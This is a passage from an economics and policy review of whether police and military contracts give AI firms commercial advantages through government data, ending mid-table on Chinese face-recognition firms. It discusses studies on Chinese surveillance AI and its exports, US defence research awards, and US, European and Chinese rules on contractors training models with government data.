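A contract could help its winner and still do nothing for the industry, if the winner hired its engineers away from rivals. The researchers looked for such harm in three groups of firms that never had a government contract:

- Firms based in the same prefecture as a contract winner showed almost exactly no change.
- Firms with the same parent company as a winner released 1.4 more commercial products over two years, with no significant change in their total.
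- Firms based in prefectures that had experienced unrest released 24 more products in total, of which about 10 were commercial.

The researchers see no evidence of harm here and some hint of a benefit. However, 24 is hard to believe as a spillover, since it is more than twice what firms gained from winning a contract themselves. A more likely explanation is that unrest is more common, or reporters notice it more, in cities where technology firms are growing quickly anyway. This would also be a problem for the main result, but a smaller one, because most contract winners are based outside the prefecture that hires them and the result holds when the researchers use weather to predict unrest.

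The study also covers only face recognition and, as the paper acknowledges, can't show whether growth there came at the expense of other kinds of AI or of research outside AI. If police demand drew computer-vision engineers away from medical imaging, for example, the loss would not appear in the data.

### Motives, news reports and small inventions

The researchers acknowledge that they infer political motive from timing, since stopping protests is not given as the purpose of any contract in the data. The threshold for counting a contract as politically motivated is also low. Unrest is very unevenly spread, with an average of 2.4 events per prefecture per quarter and a standard deviation of 18.5, so the median is probably close to zero and a single news report might be enough.

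The reports are also an imperfect measure of unrest. Only about a quarter of the events in the summary table are protests. The table implies nearly 20,000 events in total, about twice the number in the text, and the paper does not explain the difference. Censorship could distort the counts, particularly if police who are good at surveillance also keep more protests out of the news. Beraja and colleagues argue that Chinese censors have mostly tolerated reports of local unrest, that counts from Radio Free Asia are very similar, and that their results hold separately for protests, demands and threats, which censors presumably treat differently. These are good reasons to trust the broad pattern, though not necessarily the exact numbers.

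The researchers describe the new products as mostly "micro-inventions rather than macro-inventions". A shop camera system that recognises returning customers slightly more reliably would count as an innovation.

### Is there really a loop?

The paper documents three separate links: from unrest to purchases of face recognition, from those purchases to less unrest, and from contracts to more software. The economist Avi Goldfarb, quoted in MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, said the paper documents a "positive feedback loop" between the use of face recognition against unrest and the development of AI. For there to be such a loop, the additional software must also make the police better at suppressing unrest, which nobody has yet shown.

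The links also partly work against each other. If police buy AI because of unrest, and AI reduces unrest, demand for it should fall. The loop continues only if officials keep buying for other reasons, such as fear of future protests or a wish to replace old systems. That is plausible in China, where police purchases of face recognition rose steadily from 2013, but it goes beyond the evidence.

Beraja and colleagues present evidence that repression and commercial AI development can coexist, and that police purchases made for political reasons can contribute to both. They claim less than their title might suggest. They deny that Chinese AI innovation comes mainly from repression, or that the country's political stability depends mainly on AI. They also say that the risk of expropriation could outweigh the benefits of government demand.

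### Who buys surveillance AI from China?

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same four economists (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) collected data on 1,636 surveillance AI deals from 2008 to 2021, mostly from company announcements and news reports. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. China sold to 83 of the world's 100 largest economies, and the United States sold to 57.

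The researchers measured China's advantage by calculating how much more likely it was than other exporters to have an AI deal with any given country, then subtracting the same difference for other advanced technologies. The result was 47 percentage points. The measure is rough because customs statistics have no category for AI. The data on AI deals come from press releases, while the data on other technologies come from United Nations trade statistics, which use broad categories, including one that covers steam turbines.

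Autocracies and weak democracies were 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to buy surveillance AI from China, relative to other advanced technologies. American exports showed no such gap. Still, China's deals were split almost equally between mature democracies and other countries. Neither Chinese aid nor export bans by IBM, Microsoft and Google explained the gap in China's exports. A somewhat smaller gap already existed before the first ban in 2018.

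The timing of foreign purchases resembles that of police purchases inside China. In autocracies and weak democracies, a rise of one standard deviation in unrest was associated with a rise of 7 to 10 percentage points in the probability of buying Chinese surveillance AI in the same year. The probability did not rise before the unrest, and there was no such increase in mature democracies.

The researchers say that American exports do not follow unrest in this way, but their estimates are too imprecise to distinguish a large effect from none. The American estimates are also positive, between 0.11 and 0.24, with standard errors of about 0.14 or 0.15. Election quality declined in autocracies and weak democracies that imported more surveillance AI during unrest. This was true of both Chinese and American technology, although the American result is less certain. Beraja and colleagues do not claim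 that the imports caused the decline. They think governments that want more control probably buy AI and weaken elections at the same time.

In the paper, 1 of the 21 countries that imported a lot of Chinese AI during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the other 23. This comparison is likely to attract more attention than it deserves, because the difference would have disappeared if only two or three countries had turned out differently.

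The most important gap in the evidence about firms is whether the exporters were the same ones that had worked for Chinese police. The trade study adds up deals by country, so it does not show this. It suggests that police data and demand contributed to China's advantage, but it also mentions subsidies, and buyers may like the price. The value is known for only about 5% of the deals. Among those, the median was $22.5 million for Chinese exports and $21.5 million for others, which gives no sign that China's deals are unusually large. Some deals may also be missing from the data, since a firm may not announce a sale that would embarrass it.

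### What the technology can do for a government

A list of deals does not show how buyers use the systems. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) examines whether Chinese technology transfers help governments expand digital surveillance, shut down or filter the internet, and punish people for what they post.

Some analysts expect AI to make repression much more effective. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Vanderbilt Institute of National Security, 2026) describes systems that would model the behaviour of whole populations and let the state intervene before dissenters organise. If such systems work, their makers will have a growing market among governments.

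Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, doubt that AI systems for political control can work smoothly. Any system that predicts who is a threat needs a threshold for flagging people. If the threshold is low, the police harass many harmless people and create new opponents, but if it is high, they miss real threats. If a city of ten million has a thousand protest organisers, a system that wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else will flag about 100,000 innocent people, a hundred for every organiser. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that rulers end up swinging between the two errors, and give China as an example.

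Repression may also make data less useful for training AI. Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* calls this the "authoritarian data problem". People who fear punishment hide what they think, so AI systems can learn less from their data. According to the paper's abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), an experiment with Chinese censorship data found that AI censored less accurately where there had already been more censorship and repression, and that the loss of accuracy was greater during crises. More data of the same kind did not easily fix this, but posts from freer countries helped. Carnegie Endowment (2026) cautions, however, that censors can learn only so much from foreign platforms.

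Yang's argument applies more to data on what people say than to images of their faces. People who fear the government may stop criticising it online, but they still have to walk past cameras on the way to work, and the video is just as useful for training face recognition. A repressive state can therefore supply plenty of useful data to a firm that identifies people, but little to a firm that needs to know what they think.

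## Does the effect appear in other countries and technologies?

The closest studies from outside China each test only part of the Chinese result. Two measure the effects of government-funded defence research, one examines satellite images that any firm could use, and one follows artificial-limb makers through two wars. None isolates the effect of data that a firm receives through a government contract. The studies make it plausible that security contracts help firms commercially in other countries too, but mostly for reasons other than data.

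### Defence money and private research

When a government pays for military research, firms may spend less of their own money on research. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) tested this in *The Intellectual Spoils of War* by relating firms' own research spending to earlier government funding of research. They used data on industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on individual firms in France.

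A simple correlation would mislead, because governments may favour industries that are already growing. The researchers therefore used the predicted change in each industry's defence research funding as an instrument, as *AI-tocracy* used the weather. Countries usually raise or cut military research spending for political and military reasons, so an aircraft industry that depends on this money will gain or lose funding regardless of how well its civilian business is doing.

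The study found that when government funding rose by 10%, firms' own research spending rose by roughly 5%, an effect called crowding in. It did not measure sales, and the government gave firms money rather than data. The finding complicates research on data advantages, because a well-funded contract could help a firm's commercial business even if the firm never saw any government data.

### Small awards from the US Air Force

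The Small Business Innovation Research programme, through which American agencies pay small firms to develop technology, provides a better test of a single contract's effect. The Air Force used to ask for very specific things, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In May 2018 it added "Open" competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. It kept the older "Conventional" competitions and used the same review process for both.

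*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compares firms that narrowly won these competitions with firms that narrowly lost. Three evaluators score each proposal independently, and the highest scorers win until the money runs out. A firm just above the cutoff should be much like one just below it, so the award probably explains any later difference between them. The Chinese study lacks this comparison with near-losers, which economists call a regression discontinuity design.

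The equation, slightly simplified, is

Y_i = β1 · Award_iT + β2 · (Award_iT × Open_T) + controls for rank and score + α_T + ε_iT

Y_i is an outcome for firm i, such as whether it later obtained a patent. Award_iT is 1 if the firm won competition T, and Open_T is 1 if that competition was Open. The effect of a Conventional award is β1, and the effect of an Open award is β1 + β2. The constant α_T limits the comparison to firms in the same competition.

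The main sample is 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme. The researchers followed them until January 2023. The table gives the change in the probability of each outcome, in percentage points unless otherwise stated.

| Later outcome | Open award | Conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside the programme | +11.4 | −8.6, not significant |
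| Venture capital investment | about +12 | no effect |
| Patent | +8.9 | negative, weakly significant |
| Patent drawing on an unusually wide range of fields | +7.0 | no effect |
| Further awards from the programme | no effect | about three times the average, weakly significant |

For defence contracts, β1 is −8.6 and β2 is 20.0, which add up to the 11.4 points in the first row. The confidence interval is wide, so the estimate's sign is more reliable than its size.

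The money can't explain these results, because the smaller award had the larger effect. An Open award paid about $50,000 for three months' work, and a Conventional one paid $150,000 for nine months. Government data is an unlikely explanation too, because the firm only had to deliver a report on its research and none of the programme's projects were classified. Howell and colleagues think an Open award lets a start-up show investors that a large military customer is interested in something the start-up was already developing for private buyers. Managers described the same reputation benefit to Bowne, and evidence from investment and patents supports it.

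Applicants to Open competitions were also more likely to come from places like Silicon Valley and to have venture capital already. To see whether this explained the gap, the researchers looked at 507 firms that had applied to a Conventional competition before an Open one. Among these firms, with controls for age, size and technology, winning an Open award raised the chance of a later defence contract by 15.1 percentage points and of an unusually original patent by 10.7 points. The effect on venture capital was no longer significant. Among Conventional competitions, winners of the less narrowly worded ones also patented more. So the freedom to choose the project seems to matter for patents and defence contracts, while the venture capital result may be due more to the kind of firm that applied.

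Patents and venture capital don't measure commercial sales. An investor may back a firm because it expects the firm to win more military contracts. Anduril, the programme's best-known success, seems to be an example. It makes military hardware and software, won its first federal contract through an Open award in 2019, and had obtained at least $756 million in contracts from the Navy, the Air Force and Special Operations Command by the end of 2023. Anduril is the kind of new defence supplier the Air Force wanted, but it is not an example of military work improving a civilian product.

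### Firms that live on government work

Conventional winners became more likely to win further awards from the same programme, but no more likely to achieve any other outcome in the table. Howell and colleagues call this lock-in, meaning that the firm keeps returning to the same customer, unlike vendor lock-in, where a customer can't leave its supplier. The estimated increase in further awards is only weakly significant, and it is smaller when the researchers include all applications since 2003.

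Other evidence suggests that some firms come to live on research contracts, which leaves them little reason to look for other customers. Policymakers complain of "SBIR mills", firms that win award after award without trying to sell to the public or to supply the military on a large scale. In 2019, only about a quarter of the Defense Department's award winners had not won in the previous three years, compared with about half at the Department of Energy.

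Chinese police contracts presumably resemble the Conventional awards, since a police department that wants a system for 30 million faces specifies what it needs. The Air Force evidence suggests that such contracts would do little for commercial products, yet Chinese firms released more commercial software when the contract came from a place with more cameras. This may be because face recognition needs little change to work in a shop, whereas a coating for military aircraft has few other buyers. Or the data may have made the difference, as Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman believe. The Air Force study can't settle this because it has no measure of data.

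### Does invention follow the buyer?

Beraja and colleagues acknowledge some contrary evidence that firms tend to specialise after a surge in government demand, citing an early version of a study of artificial limbs. The later version, Clemens and Rogers's *Demand Shocks, Procurement Policies, and the Nature of Medical Innovation* (2023), examines American patents around the Civil War and the First World War. Both wars left many soldiers without arms or legs, including about 35,000 on the Union side of the Civil War, and governments bought artificial limbs for them.

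They estimated

ln(N_tc) = β · (War_t × Prosthetic_c) + constants + ε_tc

where N_tc is the number of patents in technology class c during period t. The constants absorb the normal level of patenting in each class and changes common to all classes. The estimate of β was about 0.95 when the comparison group was all other medical and mechanical patents. Since e^0.95 is about 2.6, the wars multiplied patents for artificial limbs by about 2.6 compared with what one would otherwise expect. Spain took no part in either war, and its patents for artificial limbs did not increase.

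The content of the patents also changed, in ways that matched what each buyer wanted. During the Civil War, the Union paid a fixed $75 for an artificial leg, although one leading manufacturer told the government that each leg cost him $150. The share of limb patents that emphasised cheaper or simpler production more than doubled, from an average of 16%. Veterans could choose from a list of approved makers, and patents emphasised comfort more than before. In the First World War, military doctors chose instead, and they wanted the men back at work. Inventors then focused less on comfort and more on attachments for jobs such as welding and woodworking. The rise in attachments is marginally significant in the American data, but it also appears in British patents.

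This is good evidence that a government buyer can steer invention, though it comes from only two wars. The evidence that firms neglect their other customers is weaker, because Clemens and Rogers counted patents and did not observe what else the limb makers sold. Some of the work may well have benefited civilians, since a cheaper way to make a leg is as useful to an injured farmer as to a soldier, though neglecting comfort helps neither. The booms also faded after both wars. Once they had the choice, most Union veterans took cash instead of a replacement limb.

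Improvements to AI made for a police force will be useful to other customers only to the extent that they have the same needs. A shop would benefit from a facial recognition system that makes fewer mistakes in poor light, but not from one that links faces to a national identity register. The Chinese results are consistent with some specialisation of this kind, since data-rich contracts added more government software than commercial software.

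### Satellite images that anyone could use

The best evidence that government data alone can help firms comes from gold mining. NASA's Landsat satellites photographed the Earth, and mining companies could use the pictures to look for geological features that suggested gold. *The Private Impact of Public Data* (Nagaraj, 2022) found that the rate of significant discoveries nearly doubled after Landsat had mapped a region. The companies received no contract or money, so the effect can't come from revenue, reputation or political connections.

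Nagaraj's 2015 draft, *The Private Impact of Public Maps*, relies on accidental delays in NASA's mapping of the planet. NASA divided the surface into 9,493 blocks and meant to cover them all, but cloud and technical failures delayed usable images of some blocks by years. NASA designed the programme with farming in mind, so its managers had no reason to photograph promising gold regions first. Using a hand-collected list of major discoveries from 1950 to 1990, the draft compares discoveries in each block before and after mapping with those in blocks not yet mapped. As a check, it uses cloudiness as an instrument for when a block was mapped. It puts the gain at about $17 million per mapped block over fifteen years, a rough estimate based on the size of the deposits.

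Small firms gained most. The share of discoveries made by new entrants rose from about 10% to 25%. In the draft, discoveries by small firms rose to 5.8 times their earlier level, compared with 1.7 times for large ones. Large companies often commissioned their own aerial surveys, which small companies could rarely afford, so small companies learned more from the free pictures. The model in the Chinese study would predict this, since government data is worth less to a firm with a good private substitute. Bombardini proposed a similar test of whether the Chinese firms that already had plenty of data gained less. Other explanations are possible, however. For example, large companies relied on prospectors on the ground and may have been slow to change their methods.

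The small firms' advantage disappeared where mining laws and politics were unreliable, and Landsat helped only large companies find gold there. Free, open data therefore doesn't guarantee new competitors.

Landsat pictures were available to any company, whereas only the contractor can use the police video. Suppose NASA had given its pictures to just one mining company in return for helping to run the satellite. That company would probably have found more gold. Its rivals would have found no more than before, and some might have given up exploring against a better-informed competitor. The same data could have reduced entry instead of encouraging it. This is an inference, since Nagaraj did not study an exclusive release, but it shows why one can't use Landsat to argue that contractor-only data is good for competition.

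A government can't get the benefits of Landsat's public satellite images by publishing its police video, because video of people walking to a clinic or a protest might harm their privacy. A police force could instead let several qualified firms train on the same video under supervision, which would spread the advantage more widely without making the recordings public.

Gold mining companies also used government data differently from AI firms. They looked at Landsat images to decide where to explore, and one good image could be enough, whereas a face recognition developer needs a great many to make an algorithm slightly more accurate. The Landsat case shows that government data can be valuable to private firms, but not how much a product improves with more training data.

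### The missing study

None of this work follows AI firms in the United States, Europe, Israel or India and separates the effect of the data in their government contracts from the effect of the money. IDEAS lists works from 2025 and 2026 that cite Beraja and colleagues, but none has a title that suggests such a test. Titles are a crude guide, though, and a relevant study might not cite the one on China.

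The Air Force method could provide such a test. Researchers would compare firms that narrowly won AI contracts with firms that narrowly lost, first for contracts that let the supplier train on government data and then for contracts that do not. If only the first kind led to better commercial products, data would be the likely reason. The main obstacle is access to records, because the Air Force never publishes the names or scores of losing applicants. Howell had to become an unpaid special employee of the Defense Department to do the research, and her co-author Jason Rathje worked for the Air Force. Independent researchers would find it even harder to study contracts with intelligence agencies, whose terms and even existence may be secret.

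### Why language models may be different

Face recognition is a favourable case for a data advantage because the police hold video that developers need and struggle to get elsewhere. The task is also nearly the same for police and businesses, since an algorithm that recognises a suspect at a railway station can recognise a regular customer in a shop.

Many other security technologies lack one of these features. A navy's recordings of submarines are scarce and valuable, but submarine detectors have few other buyers. Public hospitals may be a closer match than most military bodies, because they hold medical scans that private firms struggle to obtain and could use in products with many buyers. The Chinese finding might therefore apply better to medical AI in Europe than to much of China's defence industry.

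Developers train large language models mostly on text and computer code, much of which they can get from websites, books and public software projects. An intelligence agency's text would be a small addition. For illustration, 100 million reports of 500 words each would total 50 billion words, or 0.5% of a ten-trillion-word training set. Most of the reports would also concern matters that ordinary users never ask about. General text is therefore close to the case in which private data is a good enough substitute and government data adds nothing.

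AI technology also tends to move from commercial to military use. Bowne notes that commercial industry pays for most AI development and aims it at civilian uses, whereas governments funded earlier military technologies for their own needs. A frontier AI company that sells a model to an army has usually built it already. The company is more likely to gain revenue, reputation or knowledge of a demanding customer than data to train its next model.

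Even a small amount of unusual data can matter a lot in fine-tuning. Training a model on records of how experienced analysts correct its mistakes could help it handle long and confusing investigations, an ability lawyers and accountants would pay for. But an AI company can hire analysts, lawyers and accountants to produce such examples, so a security contract might save it money without giving it anything its rivals couldn't buy. Records of cyberattacks may be more likely to give a real advantage, because governments see some attacks that private security firms do not, and banks, hospitals and software companies want models that can recognise them.

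## May contractors train commercial models on government security data?

Police video or records of cyberattacks can improve a supplier's commercial models only if the supplier is allowed to train on them. Since 2025, most of the US federal government has barred this by default. But the rules exempt intelligence agencies and much military work. They also restrict use of the data itself far more tightly than use of what a firm learns by working with it.

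### The budget office's memorandum

Federal agencies' contracts must permanently prohibit suppliers from using non-public agency data, or a model's outputs, to further train "publicly or commercially available AI algorithms" unless the agency explicitly consents. This rule comes from *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), which officials call M-25-22. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies. Non-public data is any data that outsiders cannot lawfully obtain, so the ban protects ordinary customs records as well as classified data.

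Under the ban, a supplier may still train a government-specific model, which is a version of its commercial model adapted for state customers and kept separate from the public version. An agency can also consent to commercial training, perhaps in return for a lower price or a better product. If it consents, the memorandum does not require it to offer the same data to the supplier's rivals. The official who signs would see the benefit to the agency, while any harm to competition would fall on firms outside the contract.

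The memorandum applies to contracts that agencies advertised from 30 September 2025 onwards, and to older ones that they have renewed or extended since then. It covers federal police and border agencies, and the Defense Department for some purchases. It does not cover:

- the intelligence community, which includes the CIA, the National Security Agency and the intelligence branches of bodies such as the FBI
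- AI that forms part of a "national security system", a legal category that takes in classified networks, weapons and military command systems
- common commercial products in which AI is a minor feature, such as a word processor that suggests text
- AI for research, unless the research is meant to develop a particular application for the agency.

The rule therefore covers an army payroll chatbot but not a system that helps commanders choose targets. It also doesn't cover state and city police, who do most of the policing in the United States. In these cases, other laws and the contract determine whether suppliers may train models on the data.

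### From policy to contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can buy through, and it spent much of 2026 writing a standard clause on AI, numbered 552.239-7001. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March and gave the government ownership of everything its staff put into an AI system and everything the system produced, including logs, anonymised data and synthetic data. Suppliers could not use any of this for training, fine-tuning "or otherwise improving" an AI model, or to inform their marketing, strategy or other business decisions. For example, a firm that noticed border officers uploading thousands of shipping documents could not use this as a reason to build a product for freight companies.

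The draft also covered trained models, which a ban on copying data would miss. A company would keep the weights of its original commercial model, but a version fine-tuned on agency data would be a "custom development" that belongs to the government. The company could not use that version for anyone else or benefit from it in any other way, and would have to delete it and everything derived from it when the contract ended. A police supplier, for example, could no longer return every video but keep the algorithm it had trained on them.

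In June, GSA asked for comments on a revised draft (*General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026). *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) shows that GSA kept government ownership, the training ban, the separation of government data from other customers' data, and deletion at the end of the contract. The revised draft dropped two terms unrelated to training, one giving the government any lawful use of the system and the other barring refusals based on company policy.

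Two of the June changes affect how much data could reach a commercial product. The March draft would have let an agency and its supplier rewrite the data terms for a single order. The June draft made exceptions harder to get by removing that provision and requiring written authorisation from the contracting officer, the official responsible for the contract.

The other change narrowed the clause from AI systems in general to large language models. It therefore doesn't cover face recognition, where the evidence of a data advantage is best. A federal agency that buys face recognition for its cameras must rely on M-25-22 and the terms it negotiates itself.

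GSA issued the final clause in late September as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that it can make before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that contracting officers could use the clause immediately in new contracts and could also add it to existing ones. It became mandatory on 19 October. GSA planned to include it in a November update of the Multiple Award Schedule, its large catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, according to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comments, is still to come, so the terms could change again.

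Neither Will nor Wiley Rein lists the training ban among the terms GSA removed. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said the final clause was a stronger foundation for protecting government data than the earlier drafts.

### Records of how officials use a model

The final clause also defines "government usage context", which the March draft used without explaining. A record qualifies if it exists because the government used the model, and if it reveals how the government works or supports a material inference about its non-public activities. Several records can meet the test together even if none does alone. The definition resembles a test that Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, had proposed to GSA in July.

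AI companies learn a lot from records that contain no documents or prompts. The total number of words that a model processed last month is probably harmless, and a company could use it to plan its computing capacity. But figures showing the model's hourly use at each border post would count as government usage context, because a sudden rise at one post might reveal an operation.

If the definition is too narrow, a company can piece together what an agency is doing, but if it is too broad, the company can't use ordinary fault reports to repair its product, and some companies may decide not to sell to the government. Tillipman thought the new definition helped clarify what is covered, but that much work remained.

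### Training on classified data

In March 2026, The Decoder and Engadget reported that the Pentagon planned to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The training would take place at secure sites, and the Defense Department would own the data. The Pentagon already let models process secret documents, but training on classified data would go further.

A company would presumably bring a copy of its commercial model to the site and train it there. The trained weights, like the documents, would have to stay at the site because they could reveal classified information. Language models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, and American classification rules extend to new material that restates classified information. A company that used the trained weights in a public chatbot might therefore be disclosing secrets.

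Ownership of a model is separate from ownership of the data used to train it. Under standard defence procurement rules, a contractor usually keeps ownership of software it develops, while the government receives a licence whose breadth depends largely on who paid for the work. GSA's clause instead gives the government ownership of custom models. If the Pentagon followed its usual practice, a company might own a military model that it could never lawfully sell to the public. The company would then benefit commercially from what its engineers learned, or from selling the same model to other cleared customers.

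The best-documented steps since March involve using models on classified networks rather than training them. By May, the Pentagon had cleared eight companies' AI for such networks. The plan requires this clearance, but it doesn't show that any company has trained a model on classified material.

### What the Pentagon's contracts let companies learn

In September 2026, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described more than 400 pages of contract documents that the news site obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The documents cover the contracts, worth up to $200 million each, that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed with the Defense Department in July 2025, as well as later amendments. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting".

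All four contracts contain a provision on information sharing. It approves the companies to receive sensitive information, which could include:

- benchmark datasets for military uses, which are sets of test tasks for measuring how well a model performs
- briefings on military missions and threats
- the department's plans and strategies for adopting AI.

In return, the companies give the Pentagon access to their best language models and advise it on AI strategy. They also brief it on how well the models perform, and provide case studies of how customers might use them and projections of future progress, including risks. Their engineers and policy experts take part in simulated crises with military staff. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI.

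The provision nearly reverses the approach of GSA's March draft, which sought to stop suppliers from using government data in their business decisions. The Pentagon offers its briefings "to inform development / release of technologies". If officers explain that they need a model to keep track of events across hundreds of reports, a company can prioritize this ability in its next model, which law firms and banks will also use. It can do so without revealing any secrets from the briefing, because it only needs to know that a large customer wants the ability.

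The benchmark datasets could be even more valuable. A company that sees the tasks can learn where its model fails and write thousands of similar tasks to train it on. M-25-22 advises agencies not to let a supplier see the data used to independently evaluate its system. A supplier that knows the questions can prepare its model for them, which makes a good score weak evidence of how well the model will handle new work.

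The memorandum probably does not govern these contracts, however. The companies signed them before it took effect, and it exempts systems on classified networks. At least two of the four, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, were "other transaction" agreements, which are free from most federal procurement regulations, so the parties can negotiate the data terms from scratch.

Sophia Goodfriend, who studies AI and war at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the papers seemed to be the first to detail how closely the companies and the Pentagon collaborate. The papers are much weaker evidence of a data advantage. The provision lists what companies could receive, but The Intercept does not identify any dataset that a company received. The terms it quotes also don't settle whether a company may train on such a dataset. The contracts refer to future "iterative refinement of frontier AI models",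 which could mean improving the models that everyone uses or only the military versions. The government blacked out large parts of the papers, including descriptions of later products.

All four companies also have the same provision. If each receives the same benchmarks and briefings, none gains a lead over the others. They would instead gain an advantage over companies without such a contract, including smaller developers that might have learned just as much from the tasks.

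### One contract, step by step

Suppose a language-model company sells US Customs and Border Protection an assistant that sorts smuggling reports. The agency buys it through GSA for use on an unclassified system, so both M-25-22 and the GSA clause apply. The March draft shows how such a clause can apply at each stage, and GSA kept the draft's main data protections in June.

Before choosing a supplier, the agency tests several models on 2,000 old reports. Under M-25-22, the company should not have access to these reports. It may learn that its model sorted 71% of them correctly. It might then work harder on this kind of task, but it would have no data from the test to train on. A company in the Pentagon's programme could be in a better position at this stage, because it might receive the benchmark itself.

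Once the assistant is in use, the company can't train its commercial model on the reports officers enter or the summaries the assistant returns. It also can't train on imitation reports written by the assistant, because synthetic data is a model output and belongs to the government. The company's staff may look at the data only when strictly necessary, and they must log each occasion. The company may measure how quickly its servers respond, as long as the figures reveal nothing about the agency's activities. Using those figures to make its servers faster would benefit all its customers.

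The agency then asks for a version that understands smugglers' slang, and the company fine-tunes its model on 50,000 reports. The new weights belong to the government. The company can't move them into its public chatbot, combine them with its commercial model or sell them to a shipping insurer. It keeps the original commercial model, which is no better at slang than before. On a classified military network, secrecy rules would make it even harder to move the weights.

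Test results after the fine-tuning are harder to classify. The agency might report that the assistant misreads scanned forms and confuses two named smuggling groups. The report about the smuggling groups contains government data, so the company can use it only to repair the agency's assistant. The problem with scanned forms could apply to any customer. The March draft gave the government ownership of all feedback but banned its use for improvements only where it contained government data and confidential information. The company could therefore argue that it may collect its own scanned forms and train its commercial model to read them. The draft's wording would also support the agency if it replied that the company had used government information beyond the contract, which the draft forbade.

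Finally, the engineers return to commercial work. They may have found that the model makes fewer mistakes if it first arranges reports by date, and they could use the same method for insurance claims. Under the March draft, the government would claim workflows that a company develops specifically for it, but not anything the company develops independently, without referring to the government's confidential information. Deciding whether an engineer's idea was independent would be difficult, and the agency would probably never hear about the insurance product.

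Military contracts may give engineers more to learn. A February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract provides for company engineers to work inside the armed forces, including in combatant commands, which direct military operations. Secrecy law bars them from revealing what they read there, but they can still design the next commercial product knowing how people use a model under pressure and where it fails.

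The agency would find it hard to check whether the company follows most of these rules. It can ask the company for existing documents that demonstrate compliance, and the company must certify that it has deleted the data. But an outsider can't reliably tell from a model's answers whether a few thousand reports were among the billions of documents used to train it. Compliance therefore depends largely on the company's honesty and on what it would lose if an employee exposed a violation.

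If companies comply with a training ban, the direct benefit of government data, ∂F_c/∂d_g in the equation by Beraja and colleagues, falls to zero or close to it. Firms still learn from government work, but that work still crowds out commercial development. A contract with a lot of data could then leave a firm with fewer new commercial products than one with little, if handling the extra data took up more of its engineers' time. Beraja and colleagues concluded that direct reuse was an important part of the gain in China, so American rules, where they apply, probably deny firms much of the benefit that Chinese firms got from their contracts.

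### Police data in Europe, Britain and China

European law restricts the reuse of police data. Under Article 9 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, personal data that police have collected for law enforcement may be processed for other purposes only if EU or national law authorises it. Section 36 of Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 contains much the same rule. A French or British police force therefore can't let a supplier train a retail product on its video just by agreeing to it in the contract, as an American agency might under M-25-22.

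The European rules protect privacy rather than competition, so they apply to images of identifiable people but not to a police force's records of how often a system crashed. The directive also excludes national security, so it would not govern most work for intelligence agencies.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. If someone could extract that data from the model, privacy law may apply to the model too. A face-recognition supplier might therefore have to justify keeping a model trained on police video even after deleting the video.

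Chinese law now looks stricter than the Chinese studies might suggest. Article 26 of the Personal Information Protection Law lets organisations use face images from cameras in public places only for public security, unless the people filmed give separate consent. Article 40 of the Data Security Law forbids contractors that handle government data from keeping it, using it or passing it on without authorisation. On paper, a firm would need consent from the people in street video before reusing it for a shop's camera system.

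It is much less clear how far this has changed what firms do. Officials can authorise some uses of government data, and outsiders rarely see the terms of police contracts. Both laws took effect in 2021, after the 2013 to 2019 contracts behind the estimate of 1.9 additional products. Researchers could extend the product counts beyond 2021 to test whether data-rich contracts still give firms the same advantage. If the gain shrank while police kept buying cameras, that would suggest that legal limits on reuse work and that the earlier gain came from data.

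## Have firms with security clients come to lead commercial markets?

A few firms with security clients have come to lead commercial markets, but most of the Chinese start-ups that sold face recognition to the police have not. The studies of Chinese firms cover contracts signed before 2020, and a firm can release extra products for three years and still do badly afterwards. The later histories and published accounts of individual firms cover a longer period.

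### The Chinese face-recognition firms

The Chinese start-ups SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk became famous for face recognition in the 2010s. Hikvision, an older and far larger company, makes surveillance cameras and their software. Its controlling shareholder is a state-owned defence-electronics group. All five companies sold to the police. Megvii depended heavily on public safety and traffic products in 2019, which was not unusual. According to its share prospectus, SenseTime earned almost half of its revenue in the first half of 2021 from "smart city" systems, which city governments use for purposes including traffic and public safety.

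In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put four of the five firms on its Entity List, citing their role in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. American suppliers need a licence to sell most technology to firms on the list. The department added CloudWalk in 2020, and by the end of 2021 the Treasury had also barred Americans from buying publicly traded shares in any of the five.

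| Firm | On the Entity List since | Stock-market listing | Results, in yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenseTime | 2019 | Hong Kong, 2021 | First half of 2026: revenue 2.9 billion, profit 0.6 billion |
| Megvii | 2019 | None (withdrew its Shanghai application in 2024) | 2020: revenue 1.4 billion, loss 3.3 billion |
| Yitu | 2019 | None (withdrew its Shanghai application in 2021) | 2019: revenue 0.7 billion, loss 3.6 billion |
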